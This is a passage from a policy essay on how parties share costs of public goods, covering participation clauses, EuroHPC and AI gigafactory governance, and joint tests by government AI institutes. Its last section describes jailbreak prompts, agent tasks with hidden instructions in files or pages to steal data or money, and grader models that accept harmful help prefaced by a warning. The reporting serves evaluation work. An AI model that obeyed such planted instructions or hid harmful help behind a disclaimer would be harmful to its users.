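A second party can then reason the same way, because eight payers would still net 4.5 each. The coalition can keep losing members until only four are left. The threat to stop becomes believable only at that point, because three parties would lose money by carrying on. Unless the parties would walk away from a profitable deal, the clause leaves them with the same coalition they would have had without it.

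In some projects, the other parties can credibly threaten to walk away if one refuses to join. Suppose that an accident at one untested firm would destroy public trust in all ten, so that the tests bring each firm 10 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. If nine firms went ahead, they would lose 3.5 each, and the last firm would not benefit from their tests. But because the tests would be worthless without it, the last firm would be well placed to hold out for a special payment, as Cedar could when the chip purchase needed all five votes.

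Renegotiation may also be slow. If nine parliaments have ratified a treaty that requires ten, the governments need a new text, and perhaps nine new votes, before they can proceed without the tenth. That delay gives the threat some force even when everybody knows the nine would like to go ahead. A clause in an informal agreement between firms is weaker because their managers could change it in an afternoon.

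### Do people carry out the threat?

People may also walk away because they resent paying for someone else's benefit. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this at the University of Amsterdam in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Students played in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common project. For each point in the project, every player, including those who gave nothing, received 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in another.

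Before contributing, players said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute everything. The volunteers learned how many others had volunteered, then voted on whether to form the organisation. It formed only if they all voted yes, and it cost its members two points in total. Players who had not volunteered could contribute as they liked.

With the return of 0.4, a three-member organisation gives each member about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. The fourth player, who keeps his 20 points and shares in the proceeds, gets 44. Purely self-interested players should accept this arrangement, so the theory's sharpest prediction was an organisation of three. With the return of 0.65, it was an organisation of two.

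The students mostly insisted that all four players join. With the lower return, they formed organisations in 43% of rounds, and 83% of those organisations included all four players. With the higher return, they formed them in 60% of rounds, and 68% included all four. When only three players volunteered, they went ahead 23% of the time with the lower return and 37% with the higher, compared with 69% and 91% when all four volunteered. Volunteers had also expected full membership, giving it an average probability of more than 60%, so they were probably not aiming for a smaller organisation and getting more members than they intended.

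The chance to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the lower-return game. In the higher-return game they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be chance. When organisations failed to form in the higher-return game, players contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 in groups that had never had the option, although the evidence for this gap is only marginal.

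Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of unequal outcomes. That is plausible, but players also lost less by refusing than it appears. Even without an organisation, players in the lower-return game contributed 4.2 points each on average, which left them with about 22.5 points. By that measure, a player who turned down a three-member organisation gave up less than one point, or about five with the higher return. The same four people also met again in the next round, so a refusal could push the fourth player into joining later. In the ten-party example, refusing would take much more resentment, because each of the nine parties that walked away would give up 5.5 and be left with nothing.

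Gerber and colleagues later tested the clause itself. Their groups also had four players and a return of 0.4, but players decided only whether to join, with no second vote to reject the result. In one treatment, the institution formed only if all four joined, and in another it formed if at least three did. In the third, players first tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a requirement of three.

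The weaker requirement produced slightly fewer institutions, although one would expect more because a single refusal can't stop them. The difference was not statistically significant. Overall efficiency was highest in the two treatments that required all four players to join, or began by requiring it. Where the rules allowed it, a substantial proportion of groups formed institutions of three and let the fourth player benefit for free. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that most people are strongly averse to inequality, and it seems hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam result.

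It is reasonable to be less confident than they are that their basic findings will hold in more complicated settings. Every player in the laboratory stood to gain equally from full membership, so nobody had an honest reason to refuse. Among ten governments, one may have a new minister who dislikes the project or a parliament that will not ratify. If the agreement requires all ten to join, the other nine then get nothing.

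Asking everyone to join can also be wasteful. McEvoy and colleagues let groups vote on the participation requirement before deciding whether to join. When the best outcome needed every player, coalitions usually formed and were usually the right size. When half the players were enough to provide the full benefit, the efficient coalition formed in only 23% of trials. In another 18%, everybody joined, although half of them added only costs. Writing test methods may be closer to the case where half are enough. If five institutes can write all the tests that ten governments need, duplicating the work brings little, but those five may refuse to do it if the other five don't contribute.

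Other laboratory results are less encouraging. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) found that few players joined a coalition when members had to act fully in its common interest. According to Gerber and colleagues, easing those demands did not generally make the groups more efficient. The laboratory evidence therefore supports participation clauses in small groups of similar parties, but gives little reason to expect large coalitions to form on their own.

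### When one party is much larger

Real parties differ, and one may gain enough to pay alone. Suppose Northland and Southland can each buy test suites that both will use. Northland values the first suite at €8 million and the next three at €6 million, €4 million and €2 million. Southland, which is smaller, values each suite at half as much. Each suite costs €2.5 million.

If each were alone, Northland would buy three suites and Southland would buy two. Once Northland has bought three, a fourth is worth only €1 million to Southland and costs €2.5 million, so Southland buys none. Northland pays for all three suites but receives only two thirds of the benefit. The fourth suite would be worth €3 million to them jointly, which is more than it costs, but neither will buy it alone, so they end up with too few.

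Olson and Zeckhauser derived both results, the overburdened large member and the inadequate total, for military alliances. The extreme result, that the small ally pays nothing, depends on ignoring income effects. A country that receives free protection is in effect richer, and may spend part of that gain on more defence. When they allow for this, the small ally pays something, but still less than its share of the benefits.

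They then compared the 14 members of NATO in 1964 for which they had figures. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the correlation between countries' ranks by size of economy and by share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among 97 members of the United Nations, those with larger economies also came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, with a correlation of 0.40.

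These correlations fit the theory without proving it. Much American defence spending served purposes outside Europe, so it was not purely a contribution to the alliance. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7% while its army was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude from cases like this that members contribute more when their contributions also bring them some private benefit. A government that tests AI models gains experienced staff and early knowledge of what the models can do, which may persuade it to pay for work that others will also use.

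The large member is in a poor position to bargain. If it carries out a threat to stop contributing, it loses more than any other member, and even if the threat works, it gains little because a small ally has little to add. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore considered it useless to lecture small allies about fairness and recommended changing what each ally gains by paying.

### Changing what a refuser gains

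**Exclusion** most directly removes the incentive to leave. In the ten-party example, a party that leaves a coalition of five or more gains 2.5. If members also receive a benefit that outsiders can't have, and each values it at more than 2.5, nobody wants to leave and full participation becomes stable. An evaluation body might offer confidential results, a say in test design, or computing time. A body that both runs tests and owns a cluster has an advantage because it can reserve the cluster for firms that submit their models.

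The parties to the Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explains that such sanctions can make every country prefer to join once enough others have. But members must be willing to impose them. Barrett's later article, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), warned that powerful trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy.

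Exclusion can also hurt the members. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that an alliance has little to gain by abandoning an ally to a common enemy, because doing so strengthens the enemy. Similarly, Alder and Cedar might discover a flaw that Birch's model probably shares and withhold the finding because Birch has refused testing. If Birch's model then causes an accident, the public may blame all three firms. Withholding computing time is a better penalty than withholding safety information, because it doesn't raise the risk of an accident as directly.

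**Matching payments** reduce what each party pays for an extra unit. If Northland pays two thirds of each test suite and Southland one third, the fourth suite costs Northland about €1.7 million and Southland about €0.8 million. Both want it, because it is worth €2 million to Northland and €1 million to Southland. NATO shared the cost of common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller economies tended to devote a larger part of their income to these facilities, with a correlation of −0.54, which is the opposite of the pattern in general defence spending. The percentages may not fully explain this, because the facilities were in continental Europe and became the property of the countries that hosted them.

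With equal shares, each party in the ten-party example would pay 0.35 towards every contribution of 3.5 and receive 1 from it, so everyone would vote for all ten contributions. But each party first has to accept its share, and one that never signs the cost-sharing agreement pays nothing and still benefits. Matching therefore does more to make members contribute enough than to bring outsiders in.

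Barrett argues that **side payments** to win over reluctant parties have almost no effect by themselves when an agreement has to enforce itself. In the example, the ten parties gain 65 in total if they all pay. Each could get 9 by leaving while the other nine carried on, so keeping all ten content would take 90, which is more than they have to divide.

Side payments work better if some parties have already committed to stay. Four committed parties could offer each of the other six slightly more than 2.5 to contribute. The four would then get nearly 2.75 each, far more than the 0.5 they would get if only they contributed. But the six would get a little over 9 each, so every party would rather be paid than pay. Barrett describes a similar problem under the Montreal Protocol, where rich countries paid poor ones to cut their emissions and the difficulty became getting the rich countries to pay.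 Side payments are most useful for bringing in a party that would lose by taking part, and least useful for one that would gain but hopes to gain more by staying out.

**Repeated dealings** let the parties punish a refusal later, as in Maggi and Morelli's voting model. Suppose the ten parties face the same choice every year and agree to stop cooperating for good if anyone refuses. A party that refuses gains an extra 2.5 this year but loses 6.5 in every later year. It should cooperate even if it gives next year only 28% of the weight it gives this one, which in theory is an easy condition to meet.

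Here too, though, the other nine would be tempted to forgive the refusal and start again. Barrett's 1994 article includes a repeated model that allows only punishments the other parties would not prefer to abandon in this way, and its results are no more encouraging than those of his coalition model. In a large group, one defection harms each of the others only slightly, so they have little reason to respond harshly.

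Barrett expects reciprocity to work better among a few neighbours who deal with each other often. A handful of AI developers that release models several times a year come closer to this than 190 countries negotiating a climate treaty. The developers can quickly see who has skipped a test and respond at the next release. But a firm that expects to win the market or run out of money within two years may care little about how the others will treat it after that.

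## How do governments share the cost and control of public computing?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) reserves part of each supercomputer's time for the countries that helped pay for it. It opens the rest to researchers across Europe, including those whose governments paid nothing towards it. The EU gave EuroHPC its present legal form in 2021, with a seat in Luxembourg and an end date of 31 December 2033. EuroHPC can own machines, sign contracts and appear in court.

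### Who belongs, and what they owe

The 2021 EuroHPC regulation, on EUR-Lex, names the EU (represented by the European Commission), its 27 member states, Iceland and Norway as members. Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey could take part once they had joined one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC, and the United Kingdom joined later. The private members, two industry associations, must arrange contributions worth at least €900 million.

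No country owes EuroHPC a fixed fee. The EU offered up to €3.08 billion if the participating countries together contributed at least as much, and let them decide how to split their part. The January 2026 amendment, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), raised the maximum to €4.12 billion on the same condition. If the countries pay too little or too late, the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's contribution, or start winding EuroHPC up. This penalty would affect every country, so it gives any one of them only a weak reason to pay more. A country has a stronger reason to help fund a particular machine, because its money buys a share of that machine.

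If a country doesn't pay money it promised, the director first gives it a written deadline. If it misses the deadline, the board decides whether to expel it. The country loses its vote until it pays, and the other members don't have to cover the gap. They avoid the kind of bill that Southland's missing €10 million could have caused in the invented body, but the machine may still be short of money.

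After joining, each country also keeps an explicit veto over how EuroHPC uses the country's national contribution for research applicants established on its territory.

### Votes that change with the subject

The EU always holds half of the votes. The way the countries divide the other half depends on the decision.

| Decision | Countries that vote | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| General business: staff budget, new members, the director, access rules for the EU's share of time | All participating countries, equally | The EU plus at least half of the countries' votes |
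| Plans for buying machines, calls for hosts, choice of host | EU member states only | The EU plus at least 55% of the member states, with at least 65% of their population |
| Tenders for one machine, and its later sale or transfer | Countries that contribute to that machine, in proportion to their contributions | 75% of all votes |

The 55% test requires the support of 15 of the 27 member states, so thirteen small countries can block the choice of a host. Germany, France and Italy can also block it together, because they have more than 35% of the EU's population, but no single country can block it alone.

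Oddly, this division lets a member state that will pay nothing towards a machine help choose the country that hosts it. Norway, which may pay for part of the same machine, has a vote on the tender but not on the location.

The EU's share of the votes doesn't depend on its share of the cost either. It pays up to half the cost of a top-end supercomputer and only up to 35% of a mid-range one, but holds half the votes on both.

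Every agreement between EuroHPC and a host must give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes, whereas the organisations in Maggi and Morelli's model have no court. Being outvoted also costs a country little, because a country that loses the vote on a host doesn't have to help pay for the winner's machine. These two features probably explain much of why governments accept majority voting in EuroHPC when they refused it for ITER's budget.

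### How a country becomes a host

EuroHPC issues a call for bids, and a computing centre answers it on behalf of one country or a group of countries called a hosting consortium. Independent experts evaluate the bids, and the board chooses among them. The criteria include running costs, the centre's experience, the quality of its building and network, and the service it promises to users.

The bid must also include a document in which the host country, or the countries in the consortium, commit to covering whatever the EU doesn't pay until EuroHPC hands over, sells or scraps the machine. EuroHPC therefore has the money promised for the machine's whole life before it buys the machine. If it bought the machine first, each country could withhold its consent to get a better share.

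The supercomputer must be located in an EU member state. A country that already hosts a top-end or mid-range supercomputer must wait at least five years after its selection before it can bid to host the next generation. This waiting period spreads the machines across countries, but it sometimes excludes the most experienced centre.

After winning, the host may invite more countries to join and pay if the Commission agrees, but newcomers can't reduce the EU's share of computing time. About ten other countries bought into LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, including Norway and Switzerland, neither of which could have hosted it.

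### One machine and three countries

Suppose a top-end supercomputer costs €500 million over its life and the EU pays half. Three EU member states are Northland, which hosts the machine and pays €150 million; Southland, which pays €100 million, a fifth of the total; and Westland, which pays nothing. The machine supplies 10 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour on one of its component computers.

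| | EU | Northland (host) | Southland | Westland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | €250m | €150m | €100m | 0 |
| Votes on the tender, out of 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Node-hours of its own | 5m | 3m | 2m | 0 |
| Vote on who hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on access rules for the EU's share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU and Northland together have 80 votes, so they can choose a supplier against Southland's wishes. The EU and Southland have only 70, five short of the 75 needed, so Northland can veto the tender. If Northland and Southland had each paid €125 million, they would have had 25 votes each, and the EU could have chosen a supplier with the support of either one.

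Northland's and Southland's node-hours are less certain than their votes. The EU's share of computing time is proportional to its payment, up to 50%. The law gives the rest to the hosting countries as a group and leaves them to agree on how to divide it. A recital indicates that contributions should translate into shares of time, but recitals only explain the law and don't add rules to it, so Southland would be wise to get its 2 million hours in writing before it pays.

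Westland has no hours of its own, but its researchers can apply for the EU's 5 million hours on the same terms as everyone else. Public-sector users are selected by scientific review and pay nothing. Companies doing ordinary commercial work pay market prices and can use no more than a fifth of the EU's share. Westland votes on the access rules for the EU's hours, with the same weight as Northland.

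Westland's taxpayers help fund the EU budget that bought those hours, so it isn't the free-rider it appears to be. But it can't promise time to its own scientists and has no say in which chips they'll use.

### AI gigafactories, step by step

In 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC's law to add "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer suited to AI with support for the firms and researchers who use it. EuroHPC had 19 of them under way by July 2026, along with 12 supercomputers, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The gigafactories in the 2026 regulation are meant to be at least three to four times the size of the largest of these, and governments could not pay for them alone.

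EU governments adopted the regulation in the Council of the EU under treaty articles that require only a qualified majority, so no single government could have blocked it. They were in a hurry because countries that wanted to use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund had to transfer it by 31 August 2026. On 17 December 2025, officials gave national delegations two days to object in writing to an earlier start date. None did, according to a Council document, and the regulation took effect on 20 January.

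EuroHPC buys jointly with the countries that choose to take part. A country that wants a site on its territory must commit to paying its share before the call opens. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), EuroHPC then acts as agent for the countries that signed up, running the call and awarding, signing and amending the contracts. A government therefore gives its main consent at the start and can't refuse later contracts individually.

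Public funders can take a share in the equipment or promise to buy computing time. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), governments made clear during the negotiations that the EU may spend no more than 17% of the equipment's cost on computing time, the same amount it could have paid directly. EuroHPC has chosen to buy time.

If the EU later adds money beyond its basic €4.12 billion, "one or more" of the other members must match it, so a few willing countries can release the extra funds while the rest stay out.

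All EU member states, whether or not they contribute, vote on which gigafactory consortia win, under the 55% and 65% tests. A country's contribution determines its votes only on decisions about a site's public governance body, the committee of funders that approves sensitive changes. Those decisions need 75% of all votes.

The change gives non-payers more formal power than they have over a supercomputer, but not enough to block the programme. Eighteen member states signed the joint procurement agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The nine that did not sign are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia, which together have about 15% of the EU's population. With the Commission's support, the 18 can pass both tests even if all nine vote against. They could lose up to three of their own votes, as long as the remaining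 signatories had at least 65% of the EU's population.

The consortium that builds and runs a site may be a group of organisations bound by contract or a new company. It may include chip suppliers and must last at least five years. If a site spans several countries, each national host is responsible only for the EU money it receives, so a failure in one country doesn't make the others liable for its debt to the EU.

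The organisation leading each consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. Under the tender rules, it must also actually direct the project, so it cannot be a local front for a foreign owner. Data from the site's core activities must stay in the EU. Firms from outside the participating countries may join if their governments have an agreement with the EU, or if the call allows them in and they meet its security conditions.

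These limits don't remove the need for foreign consent, because the chips will still be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. A letter of intent is weaker than a supply contract, and a change in American export policy could delay every site at once.

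The table sets out what one unwilling EU country can and cannot stop.

| Step | Can it go ahead without that country? |
|---|---|
| Amending EuroHPC's law | Yes, by a qualified majority in the Council |
| Opening the call and choosing consortia | Yes, if the EU and enough other member states agree |
| Building an EU-backed gigafactory in that country | No, the country must commit money first |
| Building one elsewhere | Yes |
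| Spending that country's own contribution | No |
| Approving a sensitive foreign customer at a site | Yes, if the country hasn't funded the site; otherwise the agreement for that site sets the rule |
| Agreeing the EU's long-term budget from 2028 | No, every EU government has a veto |

The last row may turn out to be the most important, because most of the promised EU money depends on that budget.

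### Where the gigafactory call stands in late 2026

EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites in two groups. Lot 1 covers up to four sites, each with computing power equal to at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Lot 2 covers up to three sites, each equal to at least 100,000 H100s. EuroHPC puts JUPITER in Germany, its most powerful existing machine, at about 24,000.

Each Lot 1 site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. The limits for each Lot 2 site are €200 million and €800 million, according to Quartz (2026). If all seven sites received the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second.

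Reports of the programme's size vary so much because they count different sums. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gives "up to €10 billion" of public money, which is €5 billion from the EU and an equal amount from the participating countries. If the EU's €5 billion is 17% of the cost of the equipment, the total is about €29 billion, close to the advertised €30 billion. But according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about €1 billion of the EU money is firm, and any more depends on the next long-term budget.

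EU governments must unanimously adopt the seven-year budget that is supposed to pay for the second phase. The nine countries outside the joint purchase can't block the choice of a consortium, but each could hold up the budget. None is likely to block it over gigafactories alone, but they could bargain the gigafactory money down in exchange for something else, and investors have to plan for that.

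The 18 willing governments have pledged about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a Politico report. That is three times what they need to match the EU's first phase and 60% of what they need for both phases. They may spend much less, because they made the pledges to support particular bids, and most of the bids may lose. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each pledged €100 million for a smaller site, which is the EU's first-phase limit for Lot 1.

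Governments that stayed out pointed to their budgets. The Dutch cabinet wrote in March that it had no room for the necessary commitments and did not want to tie itself to a large advance reservation. Some countries had already put money into smaller AI centres. The Netherlands may be one of them, since EuroHPC was seeking a supplier for a Dutch AI factory that same month (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer*, 2026). Dutch researchers will also be able to apply for the EU's share of time on the gigafactories. They will face more competition for each hour, because that share is at most 17%, compared with up to half of a top-end supercomputer.

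A country can also support a site without hosting one. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* quotes an expert from the Polish data-centre association as saying that Lithuania, Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia have said they are ready to use a gigafactory in Poland. That does not commit them to paying for it, and the bid will be stronger if the four governments put down money.

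Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. A week before that date, EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It wanted to give all member states time to finish their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Lot 2 bids were then due on 3 December. According to El Derecho, EuroHPC later moved that deadline to 30 December because bidders needed more time. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

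The Lot 1 delay seems inconsistent with the law, under which countries should have made their commitments before the call opened. Some signatories may still have needed their parliaments' approval, or EuroHPC may have hoped to bring in more countries. No government cast a veto, but unfinished national budgets delayed all the Lot 1 bidders by 12 weeks, including those whose own governments were ready. Having separate lots limited the problem, since Lot 2 didn't have to wait for the same budgets.

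### PRACE and its few hosts

Before EuroHPC, Europe's main arrangement for sharing supercomputers was PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, founded in 2010. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each promised computing time worth €100 million over five years. The EU added about €70 million in project grants but didn't buy the machines.

Scientists across Europe could apply for time on the machines, and expert panels chose projects on scientific merit. A strong team from a country with no large machine could beat a weaker one from a host country, and the winning team's government did not have to pay for the time. This was good for science, but four countries were paying for nearly all the computing in a partnership of about twenty.

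The hosts had reason to accept this, because they wanted large machines for their national programmes and would probably have bought most of them anyway. They also kept the engineers and the prestige. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts this pattern. It also predicts that the hosts would supply fewer computing hours than the partnership as a whole could use.

The hosts' promises were also temporary. The initial period ended in 2015, and PRACE didn't launch a full second programme until 2017, with Switzerland as a fifth host. PRACE owned no machines, so it had little to bargain with when its hosts reconsidered.

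EuroHPC changed who pays for the machines and who owns them. The EU now covers up to half the cost of a top-end machine and receives the same share of its computing hours, which it opens to scientists everywhere. The hosting countries keep the rest. A host no longer has to give away time that its own taxpayers paid for, and EuroHPC doesn't have to ask it for more every few years. Once EuroHPC was allocating time on its own machines, PRACE stopped doing so and became an association that represents users and computing centres.

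### A grid that runs on yearly pledges

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. It links roughly 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. CERN supplies about a fifth of the capacity, and national funding agencies pay for the rest at centres they own.

Every year, each of the collider's experiments estimates how much processing, disk and tape it will need. A panel of independent reviewers checks the estimates and often asks for cuts. The funding agencies then pledge capacity for the coming year, and a board that includes all of them compares the pledges with the requirements. The board does this separately for each experiment and type of resource, so a surplus of processors can't hide a shortage of tape.

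The memorandum the agencies signed is not legally binding. But their own physicists need the grid, and the other agencies can see from the published figures who has fallen short. The same few hundred people also meet year after year, and repeated dealings ought to be most effective in such a group at encouraging agencies to keep their commitments.

When pledges fall short, the board looks for other contributors. If it finds none, the researchers have to work with less computing. Suppose an experiment needs 100 units of processing and ten agencies have each been supplying 10. If one agency drops out, 90 units remain, and the researchers can simulate fewer collisions or wait longer for results. Withdrawing from the joint purchase of a single supercomputer can do more damage, because the other agencies may be unable to buy nine tenths of the machine.

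Centres also often supply more processing than they pledged, and the experiments use spare time on other machines. ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments, did a lot of computing on Vega, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Slovenia, soon after it opened in 2021. This extra computing is useful, but the experiments can't easily plan around it because the owner can give the hours to someone else the following year.

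An experiment can cope with a shortage of processing more easily than a shortage of storage, because it can postpone processing but permanently loses any collision data it can't store at the time. In 2012 CMS, the other large experiment, recorded more collisions than it could process promptly. It could keep the extra data until the accelerator shut down for maintenance only because it had enough tape.

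## What can governments' AI testing bodies achieve by consensus?

The governments' network of AI testing institutes offers its members much less than a supercomputer partnership does. It began in November 2024 without a secretariat or formal decision procedure. Anyone can read most of what it produces, so a member that does nothing loses little. Even so, groups of members have tested AI models together three times, and in July 2026 the network published its first guide for evaluators.

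### Ten members and no public rules

The network grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement there but take part only through the European Union. Two US cabinet secretaries confirmed that September that Kenya would be the tenth member instead, according to the think-tank paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (CSIS, 2024). The paper does not explain who chose Kenya or why.

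Shortly before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They described it as a gathering of separate bodies, not yet an organisation itself. The British and American institutes organised its meetings. Adan and colleagues proposed core members with votes, associates without votes, and observers such as companies and universities.

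The US government left the details of governance for the members to discuss in San Francisco that November, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). If they agreed on any rules, they do not appear to have published them. The fact sheet described the ten as "initial members", but the same ten were still the only ones listed in July 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one member can block an applicant or remove a paragraph from a joint text.

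The members didn't set up a common fund either. At the founding, they announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but this was the sum of separate pledges. Australia was funding its own science agency, South Korea was funding its own institute's programme, and foundations supplied much of the rest. If a government had withdrawn, the total would have fallen but the others could have carried on, as with the computing grid at CERN.

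In December 2025, the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and made the United Kingdom coordinator; the United States had been the first chair. The American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their names. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported that the network's new name was meant to reflect a change in priorities. The 2024 mission statement referred to understanding "AI safety risks and mitigations", whereas the members now describe their purpose as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do.

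### One model and three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so they did not need the company's permission. They chose old tests that were too easy to reveal much about the model, because they wanted to learn whether three institutes could measure the same thing.

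Three government institutes tested the same AI model, but their results did not all match at first. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in the Singaporean institute's test and 96.4% in the American institute's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the three teams then shared their code and the model's answers. They traced the gap to differences in how the software extracted each answer and how much text the model could write before answering. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

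If the governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored at least 90%, the first results would have led Singapore to allow this model and the United States to restrict it. Singapore's institute had no obvious reason to doubt its figure until it saw the other figures. Two teams inside one institute could have caught the error, but they would be more likely than separate institutes to share the software and habits that caused it.

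On a reading test, the American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores because they chose to give the model different amounts of help. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 respectively. Debugging could not close the gap, because none of the scores was a mistake. The teams needed to agree on what they wanted to know before they could say which score was right.

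### Testing in ten languages

The second exercise, which the members published in February 2025, depended on their knowledge of different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) names the Singaporean institute as its leader, but *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.

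Singapore gave the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes checked the grades in languages they knew. On average, these human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The members did not reveal which model received which score.

The models were generally a little less safe in other languages than in English. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

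The more useful finding was that the grading model disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of English ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test required, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that checked its grader only in English would have overestimated its reliability in Japanese.

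Canada's institute, which checked the Cantonese answers, found a different kind of problem. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The same answer could be harmless in Canada and unlawful in a country with a longer copyright term. Singapore could have hired translators for the whole exercise, but it might then have missed this difference in law.

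These results come from one run per language and only a few checkers, so they are better evidence of how such tests go wrong than of how safe the two models were.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity.

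*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group contained a trap, such as a list of posts to publish that included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

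The larger of the two agents passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the smaller about 23%, far below the scores in the language exercise. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in the third group, by being unable to operate its tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong during execution. The low scores therefore reflect some mixture of poor safeguards and poor skill, which the members did not separate in the headline figure.

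Two other models graded the agents' work, and their grades differed from those of human checkers about 23% and 28% of the time. The graders classified a task that asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as an innocent request. People disagreed too, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before a test begins. That is sensible, but it requires even a group working on methods to agree on what counts as harm.

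Among the members, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, France tried another set of instructions for the grading model, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. In the cybersecurity work, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on practice hacking problems while other institutes helped read the records. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in these tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. It also reports that agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

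The first of those lessons has held up poorly. UK AISI warned at the time that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget, and its later work on hacking tasks found that models succeeded more often with larger budgets.

The United States is not among the listed participants in the language or agent exercises. The other nine members went ahead without it and chose their own tasks within each exercise. Joint testing therefore works much like an opt-in programme: if one member declines, the others lose some expertise but can still do the work.

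### What the members agreed on, and what they left open

It is harder to produce a text in the whole network's name without one of its members. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement on evaluation and five open questions, which the network published in February 2026. Most of the agreed points are hard to argue with: evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods, check their results for errors and state how uncertain they are.

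The July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, gives more specific advice to independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model until it does as well as it can. If they do this on the same questions that produce the final score, the instructions may suit only those questions. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the end. It also tells evaluators to compare an automatic grader with human judgments on a sample, which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

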